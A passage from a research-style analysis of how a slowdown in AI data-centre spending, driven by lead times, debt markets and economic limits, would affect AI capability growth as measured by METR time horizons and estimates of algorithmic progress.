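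Parekh thinks that developers will still build the planned capacity after a pause, and that the pause only moves the shortage a few years into the future or to other states and countries. This seems right for projects with a customer and a site, but less convincing for weak borrowers, who may not survive a delay of several years.

### Epoch AI's lead-time argument

Epoch AI argues in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that growth would slow even if investors remained willing to fund it, because larger projects take longer. Nobody knows what a thousandfold larger computer would earn, so investors pay for a tenfold increase and wait to see the resulting product's revenue before deciding on the next. The length of each wait depends on what a company must build.

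| Company's compute investment | What it must do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Greatly expand a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

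From the first row to the last, investment rises 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly one year per tenfold increase in investment.

Epoch AI then applies this to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion, a 67-fold increase, in a little over five years, around 2030. Epoch AI's delayed date is about 2035. At one extra year per tenfold increase, a 67-fold increase adds less than two years to a single step, but the delays accumulate because each step has to wait for the one before it. Epoch AI's date can be reproduced by assuming that the first 2.2-fold step takes a year and each later step takes longer according to how much the stock has already grown.

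| Step | Years |
|---|---|
| $15 billion to $33 billion | 1.0 |
| $33 billion to $73 billion | 1.3 |
| $73 billion to $160 billion | 1.7 |
| $160 billion to $351 billion | 2.0 |
| $351 billion to $773 billion | 2.4 |
| $773 billion to $1 trillion | 0.9 |

The steps add up to 9.3 years. Starting from mid-2025, they end in late 2034. Epoch AI acknowledges that the true delay might be four months per tenfold increase, in which case they would end in early 2032.

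It also lists several ways the argument could fail, though Epoch AI still expects a slowdown. With better tests, investors might know what a model will earn before anyone sells it. Builders can work faster, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it finished the Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers can seek permits before they have funding, a government could push for faster construction, and automation might eventually speed it up.

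Events since then fit the part of the argument about delays. Memory makers have sold their output two years ahead, grid connections take years and Microsoft's suppliers are late. But investors did not wait to see returns from one step before funding the next. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the five largest cloud companies had signed $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun. By the middle of the year the figure was about $1 trillion. Google has $924 billion of future purchase commitments. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, has contracts for $430 billion of future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, but has not yet completed a data centre.

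Overlapping orders like these weaken the effect that Epoch AI described. If a company orders capacity each year for three years ahead, its deliveries can still grow every year, and they slow only if the wait gets even longer. But the company has to commit before it knows whether earlier capacity is profitable. Advance commitments therefore allow faster growth than the cautious investors in Epoch AI's argument, who would have produced a gradual slowdown, but also a sharper correction if revenue disappoints. Bond investors have become more cautious since October, so the argument may describe 2027 and 2028 better than it described 2026.

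### Spending as a share of national output

A simpler argument is that no industry's share of the economy can grow rapidly for long. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that developers could go from million-dollar training systems to systems costing hundreds of billions because they started from almost nothing, and that they can do this only once. After spending reaches the most that companies and the economy can afford, it can grow only as fast as the economy, about 2% a year. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made a related case in 2025, adding that chip production, electricity and the supply of researchers would also become hard to expand around 2030. He argued that by then, either AI would be speeding up its own development or progress would slow.

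The four largest companies are spending about 2% of American output in 2026. If their spending grew 84% a year and the economy did not grow, the share would be 3.7% in 2027, 6.8% in 2028, 12.5% in 2029 and 23% in 2030. During 2029 it would pass the 7.3% that Britain put into railways in 1847. By Parekh's figures, American investment peaked at lower shares of output, 2.2% for railways and 1.1% for the internet and telecoms. Parekh puts the whole AI build-out at 3.6%. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, has compared the yearly increase in spending to adding 1% to output each year, according to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan CEO Sees Hyperscaler Spending Hitting $1 Trillion Next Year*.

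At 25% growth a year, the share would still be under 5% in 2030. The argument therefore rules out the recent pace but is only weak evidence against a slower one, and when spending reaches the limit depends on how much its growth slows beforehand. Once spending reached a fixed share of output, compute purchases would grow about 1.43-fold a year, the product of the 1.4-fold improvement in chips and 2% economic growth.

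The stronger objection to this limit is that it compares spending with American output, although the companies sell and borrow worldwide. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so 4% of American output is only about 1% of the world's. A weaker objection is that AI might make the economy larger and so raise the limit. In an economic model called GATE, investing $25 trillion immediately is optimal, though Epoch AI calls that prediction dubious. There is little sign of such an effect yet, and Moody's does not expect AI to raise productivity noticeably across the economy in 2027.

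Companies can also buy more chips within the same budget by spending a larger share of it on them. Microsoft now puts about 75% of its capital expenditure into short-lived equipment such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier. JPMorgan expects the industry to need four times as much finance for chips as for buildings and power by 2031, which would put the chip share at 80%. Google spends about 65% on servers and networking, and raising that to 80% would buy about 23% more equipment with the same money. This one-time gain would equal several months of growth at the recent pace.

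Companies will probably run short of cash before they reach any national limit on spending. A limit based on share of output is what an economy could afford if everyone wanted to pay, but lenders and shareholders are already objecting to spending at 2%.

### Slower growth, flat spending or falling spending

People often say "slowdown" whether spending grows more slowly, stays flat or falls. These cases differ less than one might expect in their effect on the compute stock in the first year. Suppose chip purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and that in 2027 spending rises 50%, as Goldman Sachs expects, while price-performance improves as usual. The table shows how much the stock would then grow in 2028, ignoring chips that are retired. The last row uses a 25% cut in spending, about the fall in British railway investment in the year after its peak.

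| Spending in 2028 | Growth in stock, price-performance ×1.4 | Growth in stock, price-performance flat |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 25% | ×2.0 | ×1.7 |
| Flat | ×1.8 | ×1.6 |
| Falls 25% | ×1.6 | ×1.4 |

Computing grows in every case, but by well under ×2.5. A stall in price-performance slows growth about as much as a 25% cut in spending, so a long memory shortage deserves as much attention as the bond market. The cases diverge further after the first year.

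The evidence for slower growth in 2027 is strong. In its 12 November outlook, Moody's expected growth in the largest companies' investment to slow as investors paid more attention to returns, according to Báo Mới's *Big tech groups' AI spending could exceed $1 trillion in 2027*. Only JPMorgan's industry-wide total grows as fast in 2027 as in 2026. Flat spending in 2028 is the most likely next stage, but there is less evidence for it. The main support is JPMorgan's forecast and, less directly, S&P's, and forecasters were raising their estimates during the first half of 2026.

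None of these forecasters predicts a fall in spending, but the debt figures show how one could begin. JPMorgan expects AI companies to raise about $545 billion in 2027 from high-grade bonds, riskier loans and securitised products, which are bundles of debts sold to investors. Twelve months like September 2026 would raise $276 billion. If nothing replaced the missing $270 billion or so, and if money raised in 2027 pays for spending in 2028, then 2028 spending would be about $1.13 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion, a fall of 19% from 2027. A single month is a weak basis for a forecast, and September may have been unusually quiet.

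The largest companies also have other ways to raise money. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, although JPMorgan's total may already include some of this. Neoclouds have fewer options, and Moody's warns that weaker borrowers in general could struggle to refinance loans that come due between 2027 and 2029. Neocloud failures would remove some orders, but stronger companies could take over chips and sites that still had customers, and governments would probably do little beyond protecting banks and defence computing. An industry-wide fall in spending would require the four largest companies to cut together. Their signed leases and purchase commitments make it hard to cut quickly, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have little reason to do so while their cloud businesses grow by 39% a year or more.

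## A model of AI capability when computing growth slows

If AI spending nearly doubles in 2027 and levels off in 2028, as JPMorgan forecasts, growth in the compute that companies buy would fall from nearly ×2.8 a year to about ×1.4. Whitfill and colleagues' model, which ties growth in time horizons to growth in compute, gives an estimate of how such a slowdown would affect AI capability. It amounts to a severe version of the plateau prediction, because algorithmic progress in the model slows along with compute instead of making up for it.

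### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, invented the time horizon metric and tracks it for leading models. Its researchers estimate how long a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks, usually by paying people to do them. They then run an AI system six times on every task and fit a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because the system has to succeed more often.

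METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the system can work alone. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is also an average, and does not apply to every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people as new to the project as a freelancer would be. All the tasks are ones that a computer can score.

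Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such tasks are too artificial to predict real work and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. The model depends on how fast horizons grow rather than how long they are, so a constant error in the human times would have little effect on its results. But tasks that became less realistic as they got longer would distort the growth rate.

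### From compute growth to horizon growth

The first of the model's two equations relates the time horizon to the compute used in training:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling A is worth as much as doubling C. Their product is the effective compute. F can be any smooth function. Suppose that a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%. Then:

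growth in horizon = γ × (growth in C + growth in A)

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so when quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. Halving the growth rate of a quantity that grows ×4 a year makes it grow ×2 a year.

The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β.

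Suppose λ and β both equal 1, so the growth rate of A is proportional to E ÷ A. If E triples every year while A doubles, the ratio rises and algorithmic progress speeds up until A is tripling too. If A grew faster than E, the ratio would fall and progress would slow until A grew at the same rate as E. For other values of λ and β, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that most of this adjustment takes only months at current growth rates, and somewhat longer in a slowdown.

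They then assume that a company's training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, which gives the main result:

growth in horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

The result holds only if the multiplier stays constant. The paper's evidence is that horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which would be unlikely if γ had changed much. If γ is constant, F is a power law, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The paper uses estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which make the multiplier about 0.89. Doubling all of a company's research compute would then make its horizon about 1.85 times as long, including the effect of the better algorithms that the extra experiments would produce.

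The steady growth rates are weaker evidence than they look, because OpenAI's staff also grew steadily over those years and many other explanations would fit two steady trends. The claim that compute causes the growth comes from the model's equations.

Suppose a system has a two-hour horizon and we want one of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is 83.5 times as long, or 6.4 doublings, which take 45 months at seven months per doubling. If the exponential growth rate of compute halves at the start, each doubling takes 14 months and the total is 89 months, almost four years longer. If compute growth instead falls from ×2.8 a year to ×1.4, each doubling takes about 21 months and the total is more than 11 years.

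### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model predicts that if algorithms stay the same, a plot of time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales is a straight line, with the same slope for every family of AI models. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 allow a test, because each family includes models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR normally does.

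The fit used 30 data points and gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. A single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in horizons (the shared-slope R²). The larger models did slightly worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same text regardless of size, whereas developers of the models that METR tracks probably used more text for larger ones. After adjusting for this, the single slope explained 94.9%.

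The fit covers a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute but uses only two model families. It tests the relationship between training compute and horizons, not the claim that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Both families date from 2024 and neither includes reasoning models, so the fit can't show whether the extra training that produces reasoning models has the same returns.

Some of the flattening remained after the adjustment. A curve whose slope falls as compute grows fitted slightly better, explaining 97.2% of the variation. If returns to compute do diminish, a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress more than the main model predicts, because reaching a given horizon would take more compute.

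### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. Together, these imply that OpenAI's compute will grow at close to its past rate until about 2028, then more slowly. They assumed that after 2030 it would keep growing at the rate projected for 2029–2030.

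In the forecast, an AI system reaches 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the trend continued. Reaching 80% reliability on these tasks takes seven years longer than on the trend. Reaching 50% reliability on week-long tasks takes two years longer, or seven if compute has diminishing returns.

Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. The table shows this for a system whose horizon starts at two hours and doubles every seven months. In the last column, compute growth halves after 30 months. The 80% row assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

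| Goal | Doublings needed | Steady compute growth | Growth halves after 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, half the time | 6.4 | 45 months | 59 months |
| Month-long tasks, 80% of the time | 8.7 | 61 months | 92 months |
| Year-long tasks, half the time | 10.0 | 70 months | 110 months |

The delay that a compute slowdown causes to a capability goal therefore depends on the expected dates of both. If AI systems are already close to the goal when compute growth slows, the delay will be small.

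### Faster growth since 2024

Horizons have not grown at the constant rate that the model assumes. METR (2026) re-estimated them in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was still 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, since the old set gave 109 days for the period since 2024. The new set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

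Part of the speed-up may come from how METR converts human time into difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and the leading models of 2023 and 2024 passed through the easier range. But horizons kept growing quickly after that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 60-minute horizon in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a 320-minute horizon nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

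Measurements of the newest models are too uncertain to show whether the recent acceleration is real. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the range was 5.3 to 66 hours because the model solved so many of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR now calls measurements above 16 hours with this task set unreliable.

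Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a rough substitute. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* equates five points on the index with about one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months. The conversion is based on models that METR could measure, so it may not hold for the latest ones.

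The effect of the speed-up on the forecast depends on its cause. In 2024, developers began using much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. This started as a small part of training, so companies could expand it quickly without much more total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. A commenter on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* thought the lasting effect might be to bring the old trend forward by less than a year. The forecast would then be right about growth, but its dates would be slightly too late. The index shows no such slowdown yet.

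If horizons have instead become more responsive to compute, the multiplier is larger than the model assumes. Halving compute growth would then lengthen the doubling time from four months to eight, rather than from seven to 14. Whitfill and colleagues note that their forecast overstates the delays if returns to compute are increasing.

A faster trend could also take AI systems past a goal before compute growth slows. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, so reaching 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI systems would reach that horizon around May 2027, before the 2029 date in the model's baseline and before 2028, when JPMorgan expects spending to be flat. METR's range for Opus 4.6 would put the date anywhere from mid-2026 to late 2027. The earliest of these dates has already passed, and no one has been able to measure such a long horizon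 reliably.

Longer horizons on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary research work. Naam calculates from company data that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Going from 16 minutes to a work-month requires 9.3 doublings, which would take about three years if each doubling takes four months and more than five years if each takes seven. A slowdown in 2028 would therefore delay reliable month-long research work even if AI systems could do METR's tasks easily by then.

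### OpenAI's spending plans

The forecast relies on a spending projection that is more than a year old, reported in an article headlined *OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem*. SB Energy now has $430 billion of contracts, mostly with OpenAI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the contracts may run beyond 2030, but they suggest that OpenAI plans to spend more than the amount used in the model.

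Higher spending helps less if it raises the level of compute without delaying the slowdown. Suppose that OpenAI has twice as much compute in 2030 as it had projected, and that growth after 2030 is the same. With a multiplier of 0.89, its horizon would be 1.85 times as long as in the forecast. If horizons were doubling every 14 months by then, OpenAI would reach later goals about a year earlier. Delaying the slowdown by several years would bring those goals forward more, but spending would have to keep growing.

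The compute may also cost more than the model assumes if the memory shortage lasts. As plans change, users can enter new compute paths on Whitfill and colleagues' website and see the resulting horizons.

### Researchers and AI agents

The main model leaves out researchers because it assumes that compute, not staff, limits algorithmic progress. An appendix adds them, using an estimate that researchers account for 67% of the inputs to algorithmic progress at OpenAI and experimental compute for the other 33%. If staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model.

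The difference is larger when compute growth slows more. The next table uses the appendix's equation and estimates to calculate the effect of compute growth falling from ×2.8 to ×1.4 a year, starting from a seven-month doubling time and staff growth of ×1.6.

| Growth in research labour after the slowdown | New doubling time |
|---|---|
| No hiring | 26 months |
| Main model, without labour | 21 months |
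| ×1.6 a year, as before | 16 months |
| ×3 a year | 10 months |
| ×6.7 a year | 7 months |

Companies that lose investors would probably stop hiring as well, so the top row is as plausible as the third. The last two rows would require AI agents to do the work of many additional researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours in October, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code that runs finished models. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff.

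These answers suggest that agents can partly replace compute, though they come from a survey, not an experiment. Agents also need compute. In October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The model leaves out inference, so it doesn't account for competition between agents and experiments for chips, which would get worse in a slowdown.

### AI that speeds up its own research

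The model also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Even a milder effect would change the forecast, because if AI makes research faster, horizon growth can rise even though compute growth does not. The main equation does not allow for this.

The best evidence that this is happening comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI's help with research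 accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to higher spending and other inputs. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that public models alone could suggest one jump in capability and otherwise no change of pace.

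METR's statement is about training compute, but the model also includes compute used for experiments. If Anthropic's experimental compute grew faster after October 2025, the model could explain some of the acceleration without assuming that AI sped up research. OpenAI's index is another reason for caution, because it rose only slightly faster than Epoch AI's.

If METR is right, AI assistance has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Halving compute growth might then return the company to about its 2024 pace instead of half that pace. This assumes that the assistance would continue through the slowdown, but the agents that provide it use the same compute. METR found no evidence of major obstacles to progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

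Judgement may be harder to automate than coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If so, people would still have to choose the research directions, which would limit how much extra labour the agents can supply.

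### Models that relax the premises

Whitfill and colleagues posted their paper on 23 November 2025, and its public record lists no revised version. The closest thing to a reply is the forecasting model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which appeared a month later. The model includes researchers, slowing compute growth and AI's contribution to research, and it allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. Its first major milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company.

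In that model, slower growth of compute and staff delayed the milestone by about a year compared with the forecasters' previous version, and counting experimental compute added another year. These delays are shorter than the four to seven years that Whitfill and colleagues forecast for month-long tasks. The comparison is loose because the milestones differ, but AI's help with research would explain part of the gap.

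The assumption about how horizons grow matters more than either change. With one forecaster's settings, the model predicts an automated coder in 2029. If horizons instead grow at a steady exponential rate, the date moves to 2034, or to 2030 with the recent four-month doubling time. The same forecaster leaned towards thinking that the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning and would fade.

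Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler version with eight parameters in February 2026. It predicts that AI will do 99% of the work of AI research in about 2032. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an earlier piece by a METR researcher, advises against extending horizon trends much beyond one work-month, since AI would probably be speeding up research by then while compute growth might slow around 2030. Whitfill and colleagues' longest delays are for horizons in that range, where their model has the least evidence behind it.

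## Whether better algorithms can replace growth in computing power

Whitfill and colleagues forecast long delays partly because algorithmic progress in their model slows along with compute growth. If algorithms kept improving at the old pace, a compute slowdown would cause much shorter delays. Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have been improving and how much of that improvement depended on growing compute.

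### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they compare how capable AI models are with how much compute was used to train them, and credit algorithms with the gains that compute does not explain. Economists estimate technical progress similarly, as the growth left over after accounting for extra workers and machines.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of it. They then assumed that:

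capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and training data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. It averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer still using the old methods would have needed about six times as much compute to match one year's gain, because e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6.

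Small changes in k greatly change the estimated rate of algorithmic improvement. Llama 2's k of 0.20 implies an improvement of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 implies about 20×. The method attributes more progress to algorithms when compute seems to help less. Ho and colleagues' full range is 1× to 50×.

Estimates also differ in what they cover. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper that Anson Ho of Epoch AI also led, found gains of about 3× a year between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guesses 10× a year for all training, including the later stage that produces reasoning models, and thinks the true figure is probably between 2× and 50×. He also concedes that the 2024 paper wrongly assumed every company had equally good methods at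 any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value.

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress are for companies catching up to the leaders. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. It finds progress of 16× to 60× a year between 2023 and 2025. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a small model can be trained on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Somebody has to train the larger model first, so this kind of progress would eventually end if the leaders stopped training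 larger models.

At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) estimates a gain of about 1.6× a year when the training data and model size stay the same. Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of 3× or 4× a year, but one tracks training compute, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one starts from falling prices and removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

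The choice of estimate matters a lot in a slowdown. The table uses Ho and colleagues' average k to show how much capability would rise each year if training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving. Leading models have recently gained 0.55 points a year on this scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly capability gain at fixed compute | Share of recent pace |
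|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 0.08 | 14% |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 0.18 | 34% |
| Leading models, central estimate | 6× | 0.30 | 55% |
| All training, Anson Ho's guess | 10× | 0.39 | 70% |

Using Ho and colleagues' conversion, time horizons would double about every seven and a half months in the 6× row, instead of every four, and about every two years and four months in the 1.6× row. MIRI's 60× would imply a gain of 0.69 points, more than leading models achieve with growing compute, so it can't describe progress at the frontier. All four rows are based on the assumption that algorithms improve just as fast without compute growth, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

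### Improvements that help more at large scale

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI's article attributes much of the measured progress to better training data. Companies now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with AI and spend billions of dollars on data. Some of this work could continue if compute growth slowed, because it depends on people and money, but generating data also takes compute.

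Part of the explanation may also be that some improvements save more compute as training runs get larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this on small language models. They built a modern transformer, a copy of it with four later improvements undone, and an LSTM of the kind researchers used before transformers appeared in 2017. They trained each design at many sizes, from 1.6 million weights up to 20–29 million, and measured how much compute it needed to reach a given accuracy.

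The later improvements helped by about the same proportion at every size, and most of them cut the compute needed by less than half. But the gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer grew with scale, with the LSTM needing 7.9 times as much compute to reach a low level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Multiplying the gains from each separate change would have predicted 21.7 times at the low level, so the improvements partly overlap. Studies that test changes one at a time and multiply the results will overstate the total.

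Gundlach and colleagues added one more improvement that depends on scale. An influential 2020 paper advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that they should instead increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes little compute at small scale but more at large scale.

They then extended the measured trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical training run for a notable model in 2023.

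| Change since the LSTM | Fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Switch to the transformer | 352× |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7× |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

Because these savings multiply, credit for them should be divided by their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes together save about 1,309×, and the logarithm of 1,309 is 88% of the logarithm of 3,360. This does not mean that 88% of the progress would have vanished without compute growth, because the transformer still had to be invented and it beat the LSTM even in the small experiments. But once developers had the transformer, much of the measured yearly gain could have come from using it at larger scale.

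The answer can therefore depend on which model is used for comparison. Consider a hypothetical company that trains the same design every year with more compute each time, using a "mixture of experts", a transformer that uses only part of its network for each piece of text. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows about 63% a year, because an LSTM wastes more compute as it gets larger. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the design stays 2× as efficient, so its efficiency growth is zero. The company has invented nothing, and the 63% growth would also fall to zero if its compute stopped growing.

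There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates the trend to about 100,000 times more compute. When Gundlach and colleagues made the measured difference in slopes 25% larger or smaller, the two changes still accounted for most of the improvement. But researchers have spent years learning to scale up transformers and have published little about scaling up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 paper's 22,000×, a difference that better data may partly explain.

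The study covers only the period up to 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Another estimate equates the gain from switching to those models with the gain from using ten times as much pretraining compute. Epoch AI also noted in February 2026 that AI had kept improving over the previous year although training compute had grown little. Scale dependence alone does not explain that improvement.

### What it takes to invent an improvement

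If most algorithmic improvements took enormous experiments to discover, a compute slowdown would also mean fewer new ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to add up the compute for every model its researchers trained and to record the speed of their hardware. The experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight Nvidia chips, which together ran at about 1% of the speed of eight H100s.

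Barnett then asked how many of the 36 improvements researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. About half would have fit under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 took almost no total compute, because they do the same calculation faster and researchers could check the result without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware, in one case the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s. He concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

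The method leaves out failed experiments and the larger tests that often follow a first paper, so it underestimates how much compute the research used. It also leaves out what closed companies such as OpenAI discovered, and all the work on reasoning. However, researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

The compute used to develop each new algorithmic improvement has been rising 2.53-fold a year, excluding improvements that needed almost none. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That is still very little for a large company. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped AI chips equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But if improvements need more compute because good ideas are getting harder to find, a company whose experimental compute grows only 1.4× a year could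 run about 45% fewer of these experiments each year. Researchers may instead have used more compute simply because they had more, and we can't tell which from Barnett's data.

Barnett and Gundlach et al. can both be right, because inventing an improvement takes far less compute than getting the full benefit from it. The transformer's inventors used eight chips. The 352-fold saving appears only in training runs that each use about 300 times as much compute as all the inventors' experiments combined.

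Barnett also counts every improvement equally, whereas two ideas account for most of Gundlach and colleagues' total. At least three of the 36 are small changes that each saved less than half the compute in their experiments. The Chinchilla paper used about 10²³ FLOP, roughly 2,600 times as much as the transformer paper, and would have exceeded the GPT-2 cap. A cap that allows half the inventions could therefore allow much more or much less than half the benefit.

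A slowdown in compute growth is milder than Barnett's caps, since companies would keep all the chips they have. They could still run thousands of small experiments, but they might overlook ideas that work well only at larger scale, as researchers did with deep networks before 2012.

### Whether capability would stall at fixed compute

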